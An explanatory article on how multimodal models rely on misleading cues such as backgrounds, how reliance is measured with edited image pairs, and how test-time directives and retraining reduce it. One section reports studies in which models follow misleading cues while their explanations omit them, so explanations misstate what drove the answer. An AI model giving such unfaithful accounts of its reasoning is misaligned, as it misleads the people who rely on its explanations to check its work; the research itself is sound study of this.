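# Stopping multimodal models from using misleading cues: instructions at test time and debiasing in training

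## What a misleading cue is, and the two points at which it can be stopped

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one kind of input, usually images and text. Such a model can get answers right by relying on a misleading cue, a feature that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, if water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land in the pictures a model learns from, it can usually tell them apart by the background alone. It may then call a woodpecker flying over a lake a water bird. Engineers have two broad ways to prevent this. They can retrain the model so that it no longer relies on the background, or they can include an instruction with the picture telling it to ignore the background.

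The bird's body is the *core feature*, the part of the input that determines the correct answer. The lake is a *misleading cue*, which is correlated with the answer in the training data but does not determine it. Research papers mostly call this a "spurious feature" or "shortcut". The woodpecker over the lake is a *conflict case*, an input on which the cue points to a wrong answer. A duck on the same lake is an *ordinary case*, an input on which no known cue points to a wrong answer. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses the terms "bias-conflicting" and "bias-aligned" for roughly the same two kinds of case.

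*Reliance* is how much the model's answer changes when the cue changes and the correct answer stays the same. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measures this as the model's error rate after an edit that makes the cue point the wrong way, minus its error rate after a control edit that does not. Suppose a model misidentifies 30 of 100 land birds when an editor puts a lake behind them, and 6 of the same 100 when the editor puts in a different forest. Its reliance on the background is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. Subtracting the control error rate accounts for errors caused by the editing itself, since any cutting and pasting can spoil a picture a little.

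Models differ in which cues they rely on. In one comparison by Mohammad and Younis, misleading text in the image changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B but not that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A misleading hint in the user's prompt changed LLaVA's answer but not Qwen's. So a misleading cue need not be a background. A scene can also suggest an object that is not in the picture, such as a remote control.

### Why a model learns the cue

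Imagine a training set of 1,000 bird pictures in four groups.

| | Over land | Over water |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 475 | 25 |
| Water bird | 25 | 475 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 950 of these right, for an overall accuracy of 95%. It gets 100% on the two large groups and 0% on the two small ones. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of answer and cue where the model does worst, so for this rule it is zero. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, the rule would get 50%, the same as random guessing.

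Standard training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A model that gives each of the two answers 50% has a loss of 0.69 per picture. A model that uses only the background, and gives 95% to the answer it suggests, has an average loss of 0.20. Using the background therefore removes about 70% of the loss before the model has learned anything about birds.

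The numbers are close to those of Waterbirds, the standard test for this problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built this dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining bird photographs with separate photographs of land and water. It has 4,795 training images: 3,498 land birds on land, 184 land birds on water, 56 water birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water. The background alone gives the right answer for 95% of them.

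The loss argument is incomplete. In the toy example the 50 conflict pictures account for three quarters of the remaining loss, so training continues to reduce the error on them, and a large network can learn to classify them correctly. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups. On new images they still scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. They had fitted the rare pictures without learning enough that applied to new ones, which they could have done by memorising 56 pictures. When a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting everything, standard training fitted the rare birds poorly. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

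*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a more recent run in which standard training reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst group. Accuracy fell to 33.4% when all the conflict cases were removed from the training set. Bird and background then agree in every training image, so the model can't learn from the labels which of the two to use.

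A model may rely on the background even when the bird is the better guide, because backgrounds usually take up more of a picture than birds do. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They drew pictures containing a circle and a square, made the colour of each shape carry information about the label, and trained a common image network, ResNet-18, on them. When both shapes were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger one. When the size difference was large enough, it did so even if the larger shape was less predictive. Measurements in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) indicate that a cue is also easier to learn the more closely it tracks the label.

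Real models don't follow the background rule completely. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a test of a trained model on 1,000 Waterbirds test images with the bird region filled in, so that only the background was visible. The model scored 90.6% and 97.3% on two of the four groups and 30.3% and 34.5% on the other two, a milder form of the toy rule's lopsided pattern. When the model saw only the bird regions, its worst-group score was 78.1%, higher than the 70.5% it got with the whole picture.

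### Misleading for which question?

Whether a cue is misleading depends on the question. When a model is asked to name the species of a bird photographed at a lake, the lake is noise that happens to go with the answer. If the same model is asked where the same photo was taken, the lake is the evidence and the bird is close to irrelevant.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, argue that this holds for the research field as a whole. In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they classified relied on causality. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to hold on new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it does harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers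 gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what a developer or user wants from the system.

Their best example is a photograph of a person holding up a fish, labelled "tench" (a freshwater species) in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The fish is the core feature and the angler is a cue for a classifier that can give only one label from a fixed list, but the angler is most of the answer for someone who wants to know what is going on in the picture. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds reflects a similar choice, to treat the background as irrelevant to telling water birds from land birds.

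Habitat is real evidence about species, and it seems right for a birdwatcher to use it when a bird is only a distant silhouette. Calling a cue misleading is therefore a claim about both the question and future pictures. It assumes that the cue will point to the wrong answer in some of those pictures, or that the resulting errors will do more harm than the cue does good elsewhere. Requiring a correlation to hold under every possible change of data would rule out all correlations, so someone has to specify which changes count.

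### Two kinds of model, and adapters

*Contrastive image-text models*, of which CLIP is the best known, score how well an image and a text match. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. To classify a photo of a bird, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose caption scores highest.

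The background affects that score fairly directly. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted objects onto backgrounds 300,000 times and compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object and background alone. The similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. A similarity of 1 would mean the vectors point in the same direction. If an image's vector is roughly the sum of a bird vector and a background vector, its "waterbird" score is roughly the sum of a score for each, and a lake can raise it whatever bird is in front. With no training on Waterbirds, their CLIP model scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer got 60.0% and 31.5% from a larger CLIP model, so CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds differs between studies.

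A contrastive model does not follow instructions. The words "ignore the background" in a caption are just more text to match against the picture.

A *generative multimodal model* is a language model that also takes images, audio or video and answers in text. Its input can include a *directive*, a plain-language instruction about which features to use or ignore. Roder and Schweighofer gave Qwen3-VL the directive "Ignore the background for your answer" and measured 70.6% on the worst group. They report a significant drop without the directive.

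That result is in tension with one from Mohammad and Younis, who tested ten generative models on Waterbirds and found that swapping the background barely changed accuracy. The choice of models or the wording of the question may explain the difference. Either way, the woodpecker over the lake illustrates what a misleading cue is, but it is a poor guide to what any particular generative model gets wrong. These models also pick up their cues differently. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that their pre-training uses broad data and does not aim at one task-specific label, so the arithmetic of the 1,000 pictures is only an analogy for how they learn.

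Engineers often retrain large models of either kind through an *adapter*. The common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds a small trained correction to it, W′ = W + BAᵀ, where A and B have only r columns each. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold about 66,000, or 0.4% of that. A *gate* is a number g between 0 and 1 that scales the correction, W′ = W + g·BAᵀ. Setting g to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction.

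### When a cue is stopped, and how it is specified

*Debiasing* means changing the training data, the loss or the weights so that the model relies less on a cue in every later use. Many papers also use the word for corrections made at the time of use. The cue can be specified through datasets and labels or through language. This choice is separate from when to intervene, and most combinations exist.

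During training, Roder and Schweighofer specify the cue through data by pasting each cut-out bird onto many backgrounds, so that the background stops predicting the label. Sagawa and colleagues specify it through labels. They record the background of every training image and minimise the loss of the worst-performing group. Words can also specify the cue during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) adds terms to CLIP's loss that use language to separate examples with the cue from examples without it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training made image classifiers more robust on Waterbirds and on a skewed set of celebrity faces.

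Methods applied at test time vary in the same way. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps CLIP's weights fixed and rescales its scores by comparing each new image with reference images from every combination of class and background. It also describes an earlier method, TIE, which assumes that each test image has a label for the cue. *SegDebias* (2025) corrects CLIP by segmenting the test image, without retraining or labels for the cue.

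| Cue specified by | Stopped in training | Stopped at use |
|---|---|---|
| Data | New backgrounds behind each bird (Roder and Schweighofer) | Reference images for each group (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues) |
| Labels | Lower the worst group's loss (Sagawa and colleagues) | A cue label on each test image (TIE) |
| Words | Language terms in the loss (*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*) | A directive to a generative model |

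Text supplied at test time is not always an instruction. Some corrections for CLIP use a description of the cue to suppress the matching direction in the model's vectors. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* tested methods that get this description from a language model, using car pictures with two cues at once. These methods did worse than a classifier with no correction. Supplying the true description of the cues did not close the gap, so inaccurate descriptions do not fully explain the failure.

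How long the effect lasts depends on when the cue is stopped. Zaazou and Thomas retrain the image network to give a bird nearly the same vector on any background. This helps the network identify the species but presumably leaves it with less information about where the photo was taken. An instruction at test time applies to only one input, so the model can still use the background when the next user asks about the lake.

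Some systems must be trained before they can follow instructions at test time, so they combine both approaches. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes text-only language models on instructions to focus on one feature or ignore another, with the target answer changing to match the instruction. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for multimodal models, using adapters whose gates depend on the instruction. Users of either system can then type an instruction without retraining the model, but someone must first have trained it with access to its weights and examples for the features in question.

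## Finding the cue and measuring reliance, before and after a fix

Before retraining a model against a cue or writing an instruction about it, an engineer has to know what the cue is. This is easy with Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues built the cue into the dataset. The cues a general-purpose generative model has learned are not documented, and its pre-training data is usually too large or too private to search. The engineer has to find them by observing how the model's answers vary with parts of the picture other than the object it is asked about.

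### Ranking photographs by a suspected cue

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated this search for questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" The method starts with a large collection of photographs that all contain a hydrant. GPT-4 lists 32 objects and background elements that often appear near hydrants, such as a road. It then answers screening questions about each candidate, for example whether it can exist without a hydrant and whether it is part of one. The screening drops "screen" as a cue for a laptop, because a screen is part of the laptop, and "sunlight", because an object detector can't reliably find it.

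OWLv2, a detector that can search for any named object, then checks every photograph for each remaining candidate cue. For the candidate "road", a photograph's score is the detector's highest confidence that a road is present. SpurLens sorts the photographs by this score and takes the K highest and the K lowest. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the hydrant in each selected photograph, which gives 600 answers per candidate cue when K = 100.

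*Perception accuracy* (PA) is the share of "yes" answers when the hydrant is there. The gap for the road is

PA gap = PA(K photographs with the highest road score) − PA(K photographs with the lowest road score).

The procedure also runs on photographs without a hydrant, where every "yes" is a hallucination. With HR as the *hallucination rate*,

HR gap = HR(K photographs with the highest road score) − HR(K photographs with the lowest road score).

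SpurLens repeats the calculation for every candidate and reports the cue with the largest gap. These are the averages over object types on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects:

| Model | PA, cue present | PA, cue absent | HR, cue present | HR, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
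| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o-mini missed about one object in eight when the strongest cue was in the picture and about one in three when it wasn't. The cues are often ordinary objects. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for "bird" was a bird feeder, and it wrongly identified birds at empty feeders.

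SpurLens probably overestimates the gaps, because it picks the largest of many noisy differences and reports it on the same photographs. To measure this effect, Hosseini and colleagues put each object's photographs in 16 random orders, computed the gap for each order and kept the largest. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, this gave 10.6 points, about half of the 20.4 that SpurLens found. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, a smaller collection, random orders gave 5.3 points and SpurLens 5.9, which is barely more than chance. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring its gap on the other half avoids most of the problem.

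The detector seems to be a smaller worry. In 93% of the COCO photographs they checked, human annotators agreed with it about whether the cue was present. For 20 pairs of object and cue, the gaps calculated from human labels of the cues correlated with SpurLens's at 0.988.

A harder problem is that the two sets of photographs differ in more than the cue. Llama-3.2 recognised hydrants in 96% of street scenes and 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses. But a hydrant in a warehouse may also be lying on its side or half hidden behind a crate, and that may have lowered the accuracy instead of the missing road. An experiment in *SpurLens* partly rules this out. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the patches of each image that contained the object before the model's image network processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO photographs with the cue and 15.1% of those without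 it. The object's size or angle is unlikely to explain that difference, since the model never received those pixels. Both rates are inflated, though, because an image with missing patches is unlike anything in training.

### Cues nobody suspected

SpurLens can only test cues that GPT-4 thinks of, and its prompts ask for physical objects. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, take their candidates from the pictures instead. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and a clustering step merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television". A contrastive image-text model then ranks the pictures by how well they match a query. For each extracted term e, the method computes

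Δ(e) = share of the k best matches that contain e − share of the whole collection that contains e.

A large positive Δ means the contrastive model favours pictures with e when matching pictures to the query. Parent and colleagues keep terms whose share shifts by at least five percentage points and whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

To test the method on a cue they had added themselves, Parent and colleagues turned a random half of a set of television photographs grey and ranked the whole set by the query "expensive". The method identified "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. None of the 20 best matches was grey, whereas an unbiased ranking would have included about ten grey photographs. A list of objects found near televisions would not have included this cue. When the model AIMv2 ranked a collection of faces by the query "person", the share of pictures captioned "Asian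 woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher among the best matches than in the whole collection. In a different collection of faces, the difference was 16.8 points. Of the 15 such associations that the researchers could check in both collections, 14 had the same direction in both.

The captioning model can have biases of its own, and *SPELUNKA* includes a short proof that these need not spoil the result. Let α be the chance that the captioner mentions e when it is there, and β the chance that it mentions e when it isn't. Then, on average,

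observed Δ(e) = (α − β) × true Δ(e).

As an invented example, suppose the captioner mentions a smile for 70% of smiling faces and 10% of other faces, and that 60% of the best matches are smiling, compared with 40% of the collection. The captions will mention smiles for 46% of the best matches and 34% of the collection. The measured difference is 12 percentage points instead of the true 20, but it has the right sign.

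The proof assumes that α and β are the same among the best matches as everywhere else. If the best matches are sharp close-ups, in which the captioner detects smiles more often, the method can show a difference that doesn't exist. It also can't find a feature that the captions never mention.

Another limit is that Parent and colleagues tested retrieval with contrastive models, so their results don't directly show what a generative model will answer. The method also can't determine whether an association is misleading. If rings are overrepresented among the best matches for "jewelry", someone still has to decide whether that is a misleading cue or just part of what the word means. For a generative model, the output is best treated as a list of possible cues to test by editing pictures.

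### Measuring reliance with edited pairs

Mohammad and Younis change the cue within a photograph instead of comparing different photographs. They measure reliance as the error rate after a misleading edit minus the error rate after a matched control edit.

To measure reliance on scene context, researchers start with a photograph of, say, a remote control on a sofa in front of a television. Software replaces the remote with plausible background and leaves the sofa and television in place. The right answer to "Is there a remote in the image?" is now no, but the scene still makes a remote seem likely. For the control, they use the same edited photograph and ask about an absent object unrelated to the scene, such as a giraffe. The answer to both questions is no, and any damage from the editing affects both. A model that says yes to everything gets both wrong every time, so its measured reliance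 is correctly zero, because the scene doesn't cause its errors.

Text in the image requires a different pair of edits, one adding a sentence that denies a visible object and a control adding a sentence that agrees with the picture. Mohammad and Younis use 100 labelled photographs, and measuring one model takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor. Instead of counting wrong answers, they use the model's probability for the wrong answer, which also captures shifts too small to change the answer. Counting ranks their 30 main models in almost the same order, so the method also works for models that return only text.

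They checked the editing in two ways. On two small models, filling in object-sized patches of empty background moved the answer about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The second check was less reassuring. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 edited photographs, presumably from a shadow or a leftover edge. Without those 20, average reliance on context fell from 0.274 to 0.228, but the order of the models barely changed. The measure is therefore better for comparing models, or one model before and after a fix, than for stating how large the reliance is.

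Mohammad and Younis tested whether reliance measured on edited pictures predicts mistakes on real ones. One test used photographs of objects carrying a handwritten sticker that names something else. Reliance on pasted words predicted which models the real stickers would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models that were not used to design the score. For hallucinated objects in unedited COCO photographs, the correlation was 0.78 across 18 models. It was 0.59 on a set of web images that other researchers had collected because they make models hallucinate. On those images, a model's general tendency to answer yes was the better predictor, at 0.70.

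Measured reliance on one cue does not carry over to another. Ranking the models by their reliance on a sentence that denies an object gave roughly the wrong order for stickers (−0.50), though both cues are text in an image. For six models, even a new style of overlay changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as a measurement with a single style had predicted, which is why Mohammad and Younis average over four styles. Reliance on the cue in yes-or-no questions also did not predict reliance when the models named objects freely. An engineer should therefore measure reliance using the form of the cue that users will meet and the kind of question they will ask.

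On Waterbirds, how much a model appears to rely on the background can depend heavily on the test's set-up. Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether a picture contained a waterbird, and defined the word in the question. The model was right for 96.0% of land birds on land backgrounds but only 64.0% of land birds on water backgrounds. Yet accuracy barely changed when Mohammad and Younis swapped the backgrounds. The choice of models is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because both studies included LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, which in Hosseini and colleagues' test was right for 99.8% of land birds on land and 77.4% on water. But Hosseini and colleagues compared different birds on different backgrounds, while Mohammad and Younis changed the background behind the same bird.

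It also helps to check the failures before blaming a cue for them, because the labels may be wrong. Mohammad and Younis had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, re-examine 837 questions that nearly every model had answered against the label. It flagged 722 of the labels as wrong, and a person who checked a small sample agreed with most of those flags.

### Testing a fix

The engineer can test any fix by using the same edited pairs to measure reliance with and without it. Photographs vary a great deal in difficulty, and comparing each pair with itself removes that variation from the result. The pairs should be ones the engineer did not use to choose the wording of a directive or to train the model. Chung and colleagues can also read reliance from the gates in FiLoRA, but edited pairs work on models without gates too.

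Testing a directive requires an extra control, because adding almost any sentence to a prompt changes some answers. The control is to measure reliance with an irrelevant instruction of about the same length as well. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) used a related control in an experiment where thirteen generative models labeled items of text with an irrelevant image attached. The researchers kept the image fixed and deleted only the paragraph that told the model to ignore it, which put an upper bound on how far a change of prompt alone could move the labels. Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps persisted despite several warnings in the prompt, but they had no irrelevant warning for comparison.

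For a retrained model, the equivalent control is a copy of the original model trained for just as long on ordinary data. Without this control, an improvement that came from the additional training might be credited to debiasing.

A hypothetical model checks photographs of corridors for fire extinguishers but relies on the red sign that marks where an extinguisher belongs. An engineer takes 200 photographs that show both a sign and an extinguisher, and erases the extinguisher from a copy of each. The directive is "Answer only from whether the extinguisher itself is visible, and ignore signs." The irrelevant instruction is a sentence of the same length about the file format. The control question is about a bicycle that isn't in the photograph. The numbers in this table are invented, and all except reliance are error rates.

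| | Extinguisher erased, sign left | Control question | Reliance | Extinguisher present | "Does an extinguisher belong here?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 32% | 4% | 0.28 | 5% | 3% |
| Irrelevant instruction | 28% | 4% | 0.24 | 5% | 3% |
| Directive | 15% | 3% | 0.12 | 14% | 17% |

The directive reduced reliance from 0.28 to 0.12, but the irrelevant sentence alone reduced it to 0.24. The directive's content accounts for the other 0.12 of the 0.16 drop.

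With 200 pairs, some of this could be luck. On the edited photographs, the model made 56 errors with the irrelevant instruction and 30 with the directive. If the directive corrected 31 answers and spoiled 5 others, the net change is 26 out of 200, or 13 points. Its standard error is √(31 + 5 − 26²/200)/200, or about 2.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 7 to 19 points. This interval excludes zero, which suggests the directive had an effect. The same calculation for the irrelevant instruction, with 14 answers corrected and 6 spoiled, gives 4 points with an interval that just includes zero.

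The fourth column shows why ordinary cases should be tested too. With the directive in place, the model missed 14% of the extinguishers that were present, up from 5%. Part of the apparent gain came from the model being more likely to answer "no" in general. Measuring reliance alone wouldn't reveal this, because a model that always answers "no" makes no mistakes on the erased extinguishers or the bicycles and gets a perfect score of zero.

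The directive's value then depends on how often extinguishers are missing. If half of them are, the overall error rate falls from 18.5% to 14.5%. If one in 20 is missing, it rises from about 6% to 14%. An inspector might still accept that increase, since a false alarm only requires a second look, while overlooking a missing extinguisher could have much worse consequences.

In the last column, the sign is legitimate evidence. Someone who asks whether an extinguisher belongs in this spot wants the model to use the sign. With the directive still in the prompt, the error rate rose from 3% to 17%. A retrained model could fail in the same way, and the user couldn't fix it by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

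Narrow instructions can also make models less likely to report things that nobody asked about. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), researchers pasted a disc or a yellow star onto the lung area of chest images and showed the results to four models. Every model reported the object less often when asked to count pairs of ribs than when asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected. The counting task did not include an instruction to ignore other objects. Such an instruction might have a stronger effect, so a test of one should include a few pictures with something important outside its scope.

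### Why the model's explanation can't replace the test

Earlier research gives reason to doubt that a model's explanation will mention the cue it relied on, so asking for its reasoning, though less work than editing photographs, may not reveal the cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, wrote two versions of each question, with a cue favouring the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. They then read the explanations in cases where the cue had changed the model's answer. Models without reinforcement learning for reasoning almost never mentioned the cue, however strong its effect. Models with that training mentioned it more often, though less often when it was in the image than in the text.

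A model that names a misleading cue may still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model answered multiple-choice questions about synthetic pictures of coloured polygons, such as which colour the eight-sided one was. In one condition, marks in the image pointed to a wrong option. In another, the marks remained and a written hint also pointed to that option. The polygon kept its colour, so the image always contained the evidence for the right answer.

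In a *targeted error*, the model chooses the endorsed wrong option. A *silent failure* is a targeted error in which the model's explanation mentions none of the misleading cues. The comparison used 50 scenes for which the model had answered correctly without any cue.

| Scenes out of 50 | Misleading image cue | Misleading image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a cue and named one | 4 | 43 |
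| Followed a cue and named none | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and named a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted and named none | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text made the model easier to mislead, raising targeted errors from 88% to 98%. Silent failures fell from 80% to 12%. A cue appeared in the model's explanations for 43 scenes instead of 7, so anyone who read only the explanations might have thought the model had improved.

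The explanations also usually left out at least one cue. Of the 49 explanations for targeted errors with both cues present, 35 mentioned only the text hint, 3 only the image marks, 5 both and 6 neither. Someone using them to diagnose the errors would usually have blamed the hint. Deleting it would have left the marks, which had misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes when they were the only cue.

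The samples are small, and the rise in targeted errors amounts to five scenes. Its 95% interval runs from 2 to 18 points, but includes zero once Rahimiakbar and colleagues correct for all 24 comparisons they made. They also chose this comparison as their main one after the fact. The fall in silent failures is much too large to be due to chance. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern on polygons, and the exception, Gemma3, had only 18 usable scenes. On recoloured COCO photographs, with 26 to 68 scenes per model, targeted errors and silent failures both rose in all four models. The models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

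A written hint is also stronger than marks alone and easier to mention, and the experiment can't separate those effects, so it doesn't show that naming a cue makes a model more likely to follow it. Still, if mentions of a cue can become far more common without errors falling, an engineer can't determine whether a fix has worked by counting mentions.

Smaller runs with commercial models also suggest that a model's failure to mention a misleading cue is little evidence that it ignored the cue. A GPT-6 model followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 scenes from one visual test and never mentioned them. A Gemini 3.5 model followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time.

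Asking a model for visual evidence and any cues before it answers did not reliably reduce errors. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried such a prompt across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three. On 65 COCO scenes, targeted errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. On 40 polygon scenes, silent failures fell from six to none, but the model still made 39 targeted errors. They also tried labeling the hint as an earlier annotator's suggestion that might be wrong. The model followed it in 43 of 49 scenes, as often as before, but now nearly always said so.

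Explanations can still help with the search for cues. Balasubramanian and colleagues noticed that many of the misled models reasoned correctly towards the right answer, then abruptly gave the wrong one. A program can flag such reversals in logs of ordinary use, even when the explanation never names a cue. The flagged pictures are good candidates for editing into pairs.

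## Retraining the model so that the cue stops helping

A model learns a misleading cue because using it lowers the average training loss. Retraining changes the data or the loss function so that using the cue no longer lowers the loss. The methods differ mainly in what the engineer must know beforehand. Some need a label for the cue on every training picture, while others need only a way to edit the cue or a phrase that names it.

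### Giving the rare pictures more weight

If every picture has a cue label, the engineer can give the rare combinations more weight. In the 1,000-picture bird example, giving each picture in the small groups 475/25 = 19 times the weight makes all four groups count equally. A rule that uses only the background is then right on 950 of a total weight of 1,900, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, no better than guessing. If it still gives 95% probability to the answer the background suggests, its average loss is 1.52, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

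The engineer could instead discard pictures until the groups are equal, which would leave 100 of the 1,000. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures with two cues. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. Balancing all eight groups leaves about 1% of the pictures. Accuracy on pictures distributed like the training set fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

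Weighting keeps every picture, but it has little effect on a network large enough to fit them all. Once the network fits them, the loss is close to zero in every group, and multiplying it by 19 leaves it close to zero.

*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues used, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

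where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training pictures in group g. In the bird example, the background rule has a loss of 0.05 on the large groups and 3.00 on the small ones. Standard training minimises the average, 0.20, which looks good. Group DRO minimises the 3.00, so even guessing is an improvement. The emphasis also follows the model's current errors instead of the group sizes. If land birds over water turn out to be easy, training concentrates on the water birds over land.

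Group DRO has the same weakness as weighting, because a network that fits every training picture also has almost no loss on its worst group. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. On a hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, it scored 41.1%, the same as standard training. The large gains came when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting all the training pictures. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 21.3% for standard training. With early stopping, it reached 86.0% against 6.7%, while average accuracy was almost the same, at 93.2% for group DRO and 93.8% for standard training.

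Small groups are still harder to learn from. Under the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant they tuned. The added term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for one of 3,498.

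### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier turns features into a score for each class. Last-layer retraining freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer to data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Only this balanced set needs group labels, and it can be small because the last layer has few weights to learn.

Retraining only the last layer works when the frozen layers already represent the bird well and the old last layer merely gave the background too much weight. Alavi (2026) tested this with two networks in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The first was pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Retraining its last layer on pictures with edited cues gave 95.7% accuracy on the worst group, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The second was trained from scratch to tell cats from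 dogs in pictures with four added cues. Retraining its last layer gave only 19.0%, against 71.3% for the whole network, because the frozen layers had not learned enough about the animals.

### Adding pictures with the cue changed

An engineer who can edit the cue doesn't need to label the cue in each picture, as in Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping. Pasting each of the 1,000 birds onto one land background and one water background, while keeping the bird's label, gives 2,000 pictures, and the background matches the bird's label in half of them.

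Alavi compared several procedures on Waterbirds, using the same pretrained network and optimiser for all of them:

| Procedure | What the engineer needs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing about the cue | 74.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for tuning only | 80.6% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for training | 86.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced set | 92.2% |
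| Generated edits | No cue list, but software to propose, make and check edits | 80.0% |
| Exact edits | The type of cue and a reliable edit | 94.0% |

Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then gives more weight to the pictures that model got wrong.

Exact edits are easy on Waterbirds because its pictures are composites. For ordinary photographs, software has to make the edits, and the results are worse. Alavi's automatic version compares captions of pictures that are difficult for a classifier with captions of those it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into possible cues, and an image editor adds or removes each one. On the composite datasets, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the background.

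An edit that changes the bird but keeps the old label does more damage than one that changes nothing. Alavi deliberately put such errors into 5% of the edited pictures in the version with watermarks. When the edits varied only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the faulty pictures, the bird no longer matched the label but the watermark usually did, so the network learned to rely on the watermark. Checking a sample of each type of edit by hand before training is worthwhile. When Alavi checked 50 pictures, all the bird-changing edits were bad, and the procedure dropped that type.

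### When nobody can label the training data

These procedures suit a classifier with one task and a few thousand pictures. Developers train large multimodal models on far more data, for no single task, and the data contains cues that nobody has listed. Li and colleagues found one such cue by accident. Many of the "carton" photographs in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese, often the name of a carton factory. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while that of three versions of CLIP fell by 3.6 to 4.9 points. They then found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to 2 billion pictures used to train some of those CLIP versions.

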